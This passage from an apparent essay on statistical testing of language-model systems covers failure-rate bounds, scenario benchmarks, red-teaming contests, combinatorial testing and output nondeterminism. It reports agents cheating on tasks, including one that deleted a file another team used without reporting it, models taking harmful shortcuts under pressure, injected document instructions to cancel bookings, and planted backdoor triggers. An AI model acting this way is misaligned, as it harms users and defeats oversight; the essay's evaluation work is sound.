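which is about 7.3%. Without the weights, θ could be as high as the worst class, so 7.3% is also the bound on θ. Drawing the same number of inputs at random from D would have given 0.03%.

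Hamlet and Taylor found a similar effect in a different model, one of undiscovered defects. They called partition testing a "divide and founder" strategy because each part needs a higher level of assurance than the whole, which makes each part a harder problem than the original.

Pooling the results recovers some of the loss, because the testers need a bound only on θ, not on each of the hundred class rates. Since θ is a weighted average of the class rates, it can exceed 3% only if at least one class fails more than 3% of the time. That class would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 of its tests. If every test passes, the 95% upper bound on θ is therefore 3%, whatever the weights are.

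Knowing the weights helps further. If the largest class accounts for half of all uses, the bound falls to about 1.5%. It is still about fifty times the bound from random draws, because half of the traffic has received only 100 tests. The testers can fix this by allocating tests in proportion to use, with 5,000 in the largest class. If class i gets nwᵢ of the n tests, the probability of a clean run is

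Π (1 − θᵢ)ⁿʷⁱ ≤ (1 − θ)ⁿ,

where the product runs over all classes and the inequality holds because the logarithm is a concave function. A clean run is thus at least as strong as n clean random draws, and the bound returns to 0.03%.

All these figures depend on random draws within each class, which handwritten scenarios do not provide. Hamlet and Taylor make the same point about a typical suite with one test in each of 100 classes. Even if its tests are as good as random ones, passing all of them gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses.

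### Hard scenarios as a safety margin

Testers can reply that their scenarios are harder than ordinary use, so an assistant that handles a hundred manipulative customers will surely handle polite ones.

This argument works only if d, the failure rate on scenarios produced the way the testers produce them, is at least as high as θ, the failure rate in deployment. Any upper bound on d is then also an upper bound on θ, so 3,000 independent passed scenarios would bound θ at 0.1%, and testers would not need to know the deployment distribution. They would still need a repeatable way of producing scenarios, such as a program that fills in templates at random, so that d has a definite value.

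It is hard to show that d is still higher than θ when the system passes. Scenarios that were hard for last month's version may be easy now because the developers have worked on those scenarios, and their fixes can lower d much more than θ. Hamlet and Taylor considered a release test especially untrustworthy if testers had built it from their debugging tests. Once developers have fixed a fault, there is no reason to think that the tests that exposed it provide any information about the remaining faults.

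The airline's testers might write hundreds of angry refund demands and improve the assistant until it refuses them all. The same assistant could still agree when a friendly customer writes, "Thanks, so the refund should arrive next week?" Such messages might be far more common than angry demands. The testers could check for this by sampling ordinary conversations, but then the bound on θ would come from that sample rather than from the passed scenarios.

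### What a cheating rate supports

Most published safety scores for language models are rates over a set of scenarios. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and keep them private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

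Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A gap this wide is good evidence that Astra cheats less on these tasks, and it does not come from one or two odd scenarios. Astra averaged 0.8%, so its rate can't have exceeded 20% in any single scenario, since 20% in one and zero in the other 24 already gives that average. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8%, so it must have cheated in more than 20% of runs in at least 14 of the 25 scenarios. Astra would therefore have the lower cheating rate under many different weightings of the scenarios.

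Closer scores support much weaker conclusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A company whose agents work mainly in two or three of the environments might find the order reversed. According to Faisal, the published data include results for each environment, so the company could apply its own weights.

None of the scores is a failure rate in use. The average weights all 25 scenarios equally, regardless of how often such situations arise. Suppose Astra's 0.8% came from a single scenario in which it cheated 20% of the time. Astra would then cheat on about 2% of a customer's tasks if one in ten resembled that scenario, but on only 0.002% if one in 10,000 did. Any cheating in situations unlike the 25 scenarios would add to either figure.

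TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that even a small rate matters: "Agents meet chances like these many times a day in ordinary work." This may well be right. If an agent met ten such chances a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat about once in twelve days. But the benchmark gives only the 0.8% rate. Someone would have to estimate the number of chances a day from records of real work, and show that those chances are as tempting as the ones Gray Swan wrote.

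A model's measured failure rate depends heavily on the scenarios. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for behaviour similar to what Gray Swan tests for. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports an 11% cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, well outside the interval from Gray Swan's tests. Both figures can be right, because the two sets of tests use different tasks and define cheating differently.

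Designers can also change a failure rate deliberately. PropensityBench, developed by Scale AI, the University of Maryland and others, gives an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that models chose the harmful option 18.6% of the time on average without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2% without pressure to 10.5% under maximum pressure, and to 40.3% when the harmful tool also had a harmless-sounding name. Sehwag and Siegel call the average under pressure far from the near-zero rate that real-world deployment requires. This compares an overall rate with a θᵢ, the failure rate in situations where the safe method has failed and the pressure is high. To find how much these situations add to the failure rate in deployment, we would have to multiply 46.9% by the share of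 real tasks that are like this, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The increase under pressure still identifies a condition that developers should work on.

### Red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a system fail, so their attempts are even further from a random sample of use. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants broke any safeguards, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If more beginners had joined, the rate per attempt would probably have been lower for the same models.

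The attempts are not independent either. A person who finds an attack that works can reuse it or adapt it to the next model, and someone who fails learns from the refusal. The 2.8% figure is useful for comparing models that faced the same participants. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see a failure or put an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve, since a skilled attacker would choose the attack that works best.

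A red team that finds nothing does not give a failure rate either. If ten specialists make 3,000 attempts without breaking the system, the rule of 3/n does not give a 0.1% bound on θ. The result does show that these specialists could not easily break the system with the time and methods they had, which may be what a security team most wants to know.

### Where scenario tests do better

Random sampling is a poor way to look for a fault that testers already suspect. Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program with a history of failure, late design changes or an inexperienced author. For the airline's assistant, testers might focus on a refund policy that changed last week, a newly connected booking tool, or a topic that has already led to complaints. A failure in any of these is useful whether or not the test was representative, because it proves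 that a fault exists and the scenario helps developers locate it.

Once developers have fixed the fault, they can keep the scenario as a regression test and run it after every change to the system to check whether the failure has returned. Using the same scenarios on the old and new versions also makes the comparison fairer, because a difference in the inputs can't explain a difference in the results. One run is too few when outputs vary. If a request fails 1 time in 50 on average, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

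The case for scenarios is strongest when a failure would be catastrophic. Frankl and colleagues measure the importance of a fault only by how often it causes failures, but acknowledge that the consequences can vary greatly. One deleted customer database may matter more than thousands of badly worded replies. Hamlet and Taylor thought partition testing was the only way to address such failures, since users might otherwise discover them too late. They suggested building classes from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

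Suppose the assistant can edit bookings, and its owner fears that a customer might upload a document with hidden instructions to cancel other people's flights. If such a document appears once in 10 million uses, 10,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of including one. Testers can build 300 of these documents in a few days. If the assistant passes all 300 tests, and the documents are a random sample of those customers would upload, the owner can be 95% confident that the assistant obeys such instructions in at most 1% of cases. If the owner also knows that these documents appear in no more than one in a million uses, they add at most 1 in 100 million to θ.

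This calculation gives a valid bound on one term of the sum of θᵢwᵢ, but the weight is unreliable when attackers control it. An attacker who finds a document that works will upload it again, so both the share of such documents and the failure rate among them could rise within days.

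## Why the space of inputs cannot be covered

A tester who could run every possible input would not need a random sample or a theory about where the faults are. Testing every input is sometimes possible for small programs, but not for language-model systems, even if we assume that only a small fraction of inputs matter.

### Counting the inputs

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible texts of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. Nearly all are gibberish that no customer would send. But even if only ten tokens make sense at each position, a message of twenty tokens has 10²⁰ versions, and a service with 10 million uses a day would need 27 billion years to receive each of them once.

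Testers can count situations instead of texts. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, lists factors that could affect a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The factors include the user's expertise and deadline, the file type, and whether a document is obsolete. For typing errors alone, O'Brien suggests three levels for the importance of the misspelt word and seven for the type of error. O'Brien warns that even the simplest system of this kind soon has too many factors to test.

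Suppose the airline's testers choose twelve factors, such as the fare, the route, the reason for the request and the length of the conversation, with ten values each. That gives 10¹² combinations, as many as the system's uses over 274 years at 10 million a day. Each combination is a plain-language scenario that many different inputs could fit.

Conversations and tools multiply the count again. If each customer message is one of ten kinds, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five messages. If the assistant also makes ten tool calls, and each can return a correct record, an outdated one, nothing, or an error message, there are about a million patterns of results. Together, these give about 10¹¹ combinations for a single starting situation. Testers do not fully control which combination a test follows, because the assistant's replies become part of its later inputs. Two tests with the same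 five customer messages may give the assistant different inputs as early as the second message.

Existing tests of agents cover little of this branching. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined points in the ordinary code around the model where the program's next step depends on the model's output. Of 98 such points that control the order of an agent's work, tests exercised every outcome at 14 and never reached 62. Higher coverage may also mean little. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that an agent calls at least once during testing, and notes that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones.

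### Testing every pair

Combinatorial testing is the standard answer to grids of this size. Its users do not try to run every combination. They choose a small set of tests, called a covering array, that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, or more. Here is one for three factors with two values each:

| Test | Fare | Time of request | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flexible | before travel | illness |
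| 2 | flexible | after travel | bereavement |
| 3 | discount | before travel | bereavement |
| 4 | discount | after travel | illness |

There are eight full combinations, but any pair of values, such as "discount" and "after travel", appears in one of these four tests. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors, because each test with twenty factors covers 190 pairs. Twenty factors with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but a published tool covers all pairs in 180 tests. Those tests would also cover all pairs in the airline's twelve-factor grid, since the testers could ignore eight of the columns.

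The array above would miss an assistant that makes a false promise only when the customer is bereaved, has a discount fare and asks after the trip, because none of the four tests combines all three values. So covering arrays work only if failures depend on few factors.

There is good evidence that failures in conventional software depend on only a few conditions at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected the faults behind 97% of the 109 medical-device recalls that had enough detail to judge, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six. The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern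 the interaction rule, and describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

Testing all pairs is sometimes not enough. On NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it detected over 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning faults, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. Four-way coverage of the twenty-factor example takes about 20,000 tests, which is feasible for a computer. Kuhn and colleagues say their argument applies only if the factors have a small number of separate values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

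### Covering arrays for free text

A chat assistant meets neither condition. The testers can sort messages into "polite" and "angry", but they can't assume that all polite messages have the same effect, and the order of messages in a conversation matters. The explanation for the interaction rule may not carry over either. Conventional programs usually branch on a few variables at a time, whereas every token in a model's input can influence the next token it generates. A failure might still depend on only two or three features of the text, but testers would need experiments to establish that, because they can't determine it from the code.

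In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues applied combinatorial testing to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They checked whether its answers to multiple-choice questions changed when they reordered the four options. Of the 24 possible orderings, a covering array of six includes every relative order of any three options. In the four subjects where the researchers could also run all 24, those six found 78% to 100% of the questions whose answers changed.

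This is encouraging, but the case is easy because it has a single factor with only 24 possible orderings. The study compared the array only with exhaustive testing, not with random selection. If an answer changes in half of all orderings, six random orderings would reveal the change more than 98% of the time. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering. Covering arrays normally assume deterministic software, where one test per combination is enough, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest studying how many repetitions a language model would need.

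*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a larger experiment, gave less encouraging results. It tested four vision-language models on 1,500 questions about photographs. It damaged the photograph in one of five ways, such as blurring, and the question in one of five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This makes 400 combinations per question, few enough to run them all. On one question, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was blurred and when only the question had character errors, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

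For the two Qwen models, between 26% and 29% of the questions that passed every test with a single change failed at least one test that combined changes, but fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined-change tests on those questions failed. About 90% of these failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, so most were not random variation.

Covering arrays of 25 tests found on average 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. Random selection of 25 combinations found about 43%, and starting with the strongest damage found 65% and 68%. Using failures recorded on other photographs to decide what to test first found the most, 80% to 81%. Records from other models worked about as well as records from the same model.

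Pairwise testing was not certain to find these failures, even though each involves just two changes, one to the photograph and one to the question. The arrays treated the kind of damage and its strength as separate factors, so a failure that needs a particular blur strength and a particular level of typing errors involves four factors. If Wan and Wang had treated "blur at strength 2" as a single value, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 combinations. A covering array's guarantee therefore depends on how the tester divides inputs into factors, and free text has no natural division.

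### A block of failures hidden at random

Perhaps a cleverer method could do better by choosing each test in light of the earlier results. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that no method can do this in general. Their theorem concerns systems that take an input of n bits and either pass or fail on it. The tester may choose inputs freely, at random or adaptively, but can't look inside the system. The aim is to estimate how many of the 2ⁿ inputs fail, to within an error of M. If the number of tests T satisfies

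T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

no tester can achieve this with probability of at least 2/3 for every system in the class. The class contains all systems that a logic circuit of a given size can compute, and the result holds for any size above a small multiple of n.

The proof uses a system whose failures depend on a fair coin toss. On heads, the system never fails. On tails, it fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, with inputs ordered as binary numbers.

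Suppose a tester follows any fixed rule for choosing inputs. As long as every test passes, the rule always leads to the same T inputs. A randomly placed block contains at least one of them with probability at most about T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which the condition limits to 1/4. So even if the block exists, every test passes with probability at least about 3/4.

After a clean run, the tester must give the same estimate whether or not the block exists. An estimate of M or less is off by more than M if the block exists, and a higher estimate is off by more than M if it doesn't. Zero is the better estimate because a clean run makes the harmless system more likely. But it is still off by more than M whenever the coin landed tails and the tests missed the block, which happens with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, more than the permitted 1/3. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it only picks among fixed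 rules.

Knowing that the system is simple does not help either. A system needs only to check whether the input lies between two numbers to fail on a block of inputs, and a very small circuit can do that. Wu and colleagues point out that the limit holds even when the number of tests exceeds the length of a full description of the system.

A 40-bit input, the length of five characters of plain text, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, close to the number of combinations in the airline's grid. With a million tests, the condition allows 2M + 1 to be as large as 274,877, so the tests cannot reliably distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails on a block of 274,877 inputs. Random tests would hit such a block 22% of the time, and evenly spaced tests, which are the best possible, would hit it 25% of the time.

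Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for logic circuits and expect similar results for neural networks. The block is artificial, but a backdoor in a language model would behave much like it. The model would work normally unless the input contained a phrase that someone had planted during training.

### When structure makes certification possible

Wu and colleagues also give an example where a few tests are enough. Suppose the testers know that the system computes a parity function, meaning that it fails if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, but they do not know which bits it counts. If it counts none, it never fails. Otherwise, it fails on exactly half of all inputs, so the probability that it passes twenty random tests is only about one in a million.

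The testers can even determine the system's behaviour on all 1.1 trillion inputs with certainty, using 40 tests. They run each input that contains a single 1, which fails exactly when the system selects that bit.

Whether a test result constrains the untested inputs depends on what the testers already know about the system. If they know it computes a parity function, each result narrows the possible outputs on other inputs, but if they know only that it is a small circuit, they cannot infer from a pass on one input that its neighbour will pass. Testing cannot supply this knowledge, because a system with a hidden block can pass the same tests as one without.

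Nobody knows of comparable structure in a large language model, but engineers can build some into the system around it. The airline could have ordinary code use the fare type, travel date and reason to decide whether a customer is eligible for a refund. The model would only choose among a few approved statements. The testers could then check every combination the code accepts. They would still have to show that the model can't promise a refund in its own words.

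### Every input, or the average

About 1 in 4 million of the 1.1 trillion inputs fail (274,877 in total). If users choose inputs uniformly, θ is also about 1 in 4 million, and a service with 10 million uses a day would have two or three failures daily, which its owner might accept.

The theorem is consistent with the bounds from direct sampling. A million random tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above 3 in a million, and the hidden block causes failures at a much lower rate. For T tests, the direct-sampling bound is 3/T, and the theorem shows that no strategy can reliably distinguish a rate of 1/(4T) from zero. Neither figure depends on the number of possible inputs. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

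No set of tests can cover the inputs, but that alone does not prevent testers from bounding θ. Wu and colleagues note that random sampling from a fixed distribution gives valid estimates without any assumption about the model's structure. The size of the input space does undermine confidence that rests on coverage, such as the belief that a suite of 10,000 scenarios covers everything important.

Some claims do concern every input. If an attacker can profit from a single failure, the average over ordinary customers is the wrong quantity. An attacker who searches blindly has no better odds per attempt than a tester, but attackers may make more attempts, share what they find, or know about a backdoor because they planted it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore applies one kind of statistical estimate only to attackers with no more resources than the tester and no more efficient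 tools. Against stronger attackers, the owner needs protection that does not depend on the model's reply, such as a limit on what the assistant can do to a booking.

### Estimating what testers have not seen

Testers who can't observe every behaviour of a program can still estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzers, which automatically generate huge numbers of test inputs. It treats each test as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program being tested as a species.

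The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind as

f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose the airline's testers draw 1,000 conversations from D and find 40 failures. Eighteen are false bereavement promises, nine are wrong baggage fees, four are invented flight times and two are wrong check-in deadlines. The other seven are each the only failure of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate divides these seven by the 1,000 conversations, which gives about a 0.7% chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure. If the developers could fix all eleven kinds completely and without side effects, the failure rate would fall from about 4% to about 0.7%.

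To see why the formula works, suppose a kind of failure occurs with probability q per conversation. The chance that it is absent from n conversations and appears in the next is q(1 − q)ⁿ. Its average contribution to f₁/n is q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. The totals over all kinds of failure are therefore nearly equal, so the testers can use the formula without knowing how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

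However, the estimate is not a bound. If the 1,000 conversations contained no failures, f₁ and the estimate would both be zero, and the ordinary error bar has the same flaw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that, with 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the true value. In this example, a bound on the rate of all failures, old and new, is much tighter, at about 5%.

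*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a better upper confidence bound. Testers can check it after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, without the extra risk of error that normally comes from using interim results to decide when to stop.

The method works like a bet. The testers start with one unit of imaginary money and suppose that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 10%. After each session, they multiply the money by 1.1 if nothing new appears and by 0.1 if something does. While the supposition is true, the money does not grow on average, since even at exactly 10% the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so if it reaches 20, the testers can conclude that the chance of a new kind of failure has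 fallen below 10%. This takes 32 sessions if nothing new appears, and about 24 more for each new kind. Li and colleagues average over many sizes of bet and many starting times, so that a burst of early discoveries does not delay the result too long.

They tried it on records of people using coding agents, in which a judge model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. They treated these records as the whole population and drew sessions from them at random. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of the next session showing a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is a modest target, because at most 21% of the sessions contained any failure. Certifying a bound of one in a million would still take at least about three million sessions, as with direct sampling.

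All these figures depend on what counts as a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate would be 4%, the full observed failure rate, if the airline's testers treated every failure as unique, and zero after the second failure if they treated all failures as one kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect on data from wearable motion sensors. Splitting 14 activities into 78 states, by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, raised the estimated share of use in rarely observed states. For the airline, a sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if one fix removes both, which is one of the definitions Li and colleagues suggest.

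These results also depend on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Böhme's estimates describe what the fuzzer would find if it kept running. Li and colleagues' bound applies to actual use if the sessions come from D or the testers know how to reweight them.

### Fixing failures one at a time

Most developers improve a system by fixing failures as they appear. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this can ever make a system very reliable.

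The pessimists argue that once developers have removed the common problems, the rest come from unusual combinations of circumstances, each different from the others. If any six of a car's 100 subsystems can interact badly, there are about 1.2 billion sets of six where a problem could occur. That is far too many to work through, and fixing one does nothing for the rest. Calculating the number as 100⁶ gives a trillion, but that counts every ordering of the same six subsystems separately.

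The optimists reply that a system can have many possible failures and still be unlikely to fail. They say the mistakes self-driving cars actually make are more often simple ones, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a cyclist. They also point out that the largest technology companies have built extremely complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them. The pessimists answer that this software still has many bugs, which its makers can tolerate because few of them kill anyone. The optimists accept that some failures will remain, but think that many products only need to be reliable enough, and that repairs can make them so.

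Both sides can be right, because the outcome depends on how the failure rate is spread over the faults. If one fault causes nine tenths of all failures, repairing it removes most of them. Suppose instead that one fault causes a failure in 1 of 1,000 uses, ten faults each cause one in 1 of 10,000, a hundred each in 1 of 100,000, and a thousand each in 1 of a million. Each group adds 1 in 1,000 to θ. Assume the developers notice every failure and each repair is perfect.

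| Uses observed | Faults fixed, on average | Failures left per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 169 | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 743 | 0.4 |

After the first row or two, each tenfold increase in use lowers the failure rate by about one per 1,000, but takes many more repairs. A service with 10 million uses a day could find nearly all of these faults within a day if someone recognised the failures. If a company tested 10,000 conversations before release, its system would still have more than half its original failure rate.

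The Good–Turing estimate can help developers judge how much of the failure rate they would remove by repairing the kinds of failure they have found. If most failures in a random sample are of kinds seen only once, repairing those kinds will leave most of the failure rate in place. Developers then need changes that prevent many kinds of failure at once, such as better training or a separate check on every refund promise. If even one occurrence of a failure would be unacceptable, they need such changes before release.

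## How failure varies between runs and between wordings

Testers who see one acceptable reply to a request have learned little about the next reply to the same request, and even less about the reply to a customer who words the request differently. Both kinds of variation affect how testers should spend their budget.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

Most of the variation between runs comes from the random draw of each token. Because the temperature changes p(x), testers should use the temperature that customers will get.

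Greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes the random draw but leaves a smaller source of variation. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference like this can change which one is selected.

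*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and software built for speed divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's use of the service can change a customer's reply.

The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software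 was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 replies in a separate test with a smaller model.

This fix works only within one type of chip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common number format that keeps few digits, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem. A format with more digits reduced the variation a lot. The 2026 paper describes software that gives identical results on different chips.

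A fixed random seed doesn't guarantee the same output on every run, though many users expect it to, and Willison (2025) says the question of why it doesn't is very common. The seed is the number from which the software generates its sequence of random draws. With the same seed and exactly the same token probabilities, the model produces the same output. If rounding shifts a probability slightly, a draw close to the boundary between two tokens can select the other one, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

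Repeating a request with a fixed seed does not help testers estimate p(x), even if the seed reproduces the reply exactly. If a bereavement request fails 1 time in 50, most seeds give a good reply, and a tester who repeats the request 1,000 times with one of those seeds sees the same good reply every time. Those 1,000 runs count as one test, and customers will get other seeds. A fixed seed is useful for debugging, because developers can reproduce a failure while they look for its cause.

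The airline could also remove the randomness from the live service by using greedy decoding and software that always adds numbers in the same order. Each exact input would then either always fail or never fail, so p(x) would be 0 or 1, but θ would not necessarily fall. An assistant that used to make a false promise occasionally with either wording might now make one to every customer who writes "my late grandmother" and to none who write "my grandmother, who died".

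### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, such as requests for help deceiving people, and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Five small open-weight models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

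| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. But at temperature 1.0, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose steadily as the researchers drew more samples.

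False alarms by the judge are a bigger worry, because it checks 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The Olmo result makes false alarms unlikely to be the main explanation. Even if every Olmo answer flagged as harmful were a false alarm, and these were spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms would account for 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. This assumes that the judge is about equally accurate on both models' answers, which nobody has shown.

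Many of the requests behind the 74% may fail very rarely, because a request with p(x) = 1/10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. The 74% is therefore not a failure rate. Suppose one model always answers the same 2% of harmful requests and never answers the others, while a second model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering any harmful request. After one try per request, the first model has answered 2% of the requests and the second 0.1%. After 1,000 tries per request, the figures are 2% and 63%, although the first model's average failure rate is still 20 times higher. A similar reversal happened in the experiment, where Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request and less safe after 1,000.

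If each person asks once, the average failure rate determines how many harmful answers the service gives. But someone who can resubmit a request as often as they like needs only one harmful answer, so a system that fails on that request 1 time in 1,000 offers little protection against them.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each request. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases that different users might type, not attempts to trick the tested model. The researchers estimated p(x) for each wording with importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

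Rewording often shifted p(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Phi-4's rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45.

The smallest of these numbers are rough. A probability of 10⁻⁷ is far too low to check with 10,000 direct samples, and picking the worst of 25 estimates favours those that happen to be too high. The large values are easy to check, though, and Angell and colleagues did so by directly sampling answers to the wordings with the highest estimates. Harmful answers did appear in fewer samples.

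Running one wording many times does not show how often the others fail. If customers used the 26 wordings of the request about prejudice equally often, Llama-3.1-8B's average failure probability would be at least 0.28/26, or about 1%, because the worst wording alone contributes that much. But a tester who ran only the original wording a million times would probably see no failures.

### More prompts or more runs

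Suppose testers draw m prompts independently from D, run each one k times, and estimate θ by the overall share of failures. The variance of this estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(p(x))/m + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(mk).

Here E is the average over prompts drawn from D. For a single prompt, the observed share of failures varies around p(x) with variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/k, because each run fails independently with probability p(x). Averaging this variance over prompts gives the second term, which shrinks as testers add runs of any kind. The first term reflects how much the result depends on which prompts the testers drew. It is large when p(x) differs widely between prompts, and only more prompts can reduce it.

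Two systems can have the same failure rate, θ = 0.0001, but differ in how likely testing is to reveal a failure. In the first, every prompt fails 1 time in 10,000. In the second, one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do. If testers run 100 prompts 1,000 times each, they see ten failures on average from the first system, and the chance of seeing none is only e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. They see a failure from the second system only if at least one of the 100 prompts is one that always fails, which has a probability of about 1%.

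The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure for four ways of dividing the same 100,000 runs. It also includes a third system between these extremes, in which one prompt in 100 fails 1% of the time.

| Prompts × runs per prompt | Every prompt fails 1 in 10,000 times | 1 in 100 prompts fails 1% of the time | 1 in 10,000 prompts always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 1% |
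| 1,000 × 100 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 10% |
| 10,000 × 10 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 63% |
| 100,000 × 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With one run per prompt, all three systems look the same, because each run fails with probability θ however the failures are distributed. For the same reason, the 3/n bound from direct sampling needs no assumption about p(x).

If testers repeat prompts, the guaranteed bound depends only on the number of prompts. A prompt passes all k runs with probability (1 − p(x))ᵏ, which is at most 1 − p(x). The average of 1 − p(x) over D is 1 − θ, so m prompts all pass every run with probability at most

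(1 − θ)ᵐ.

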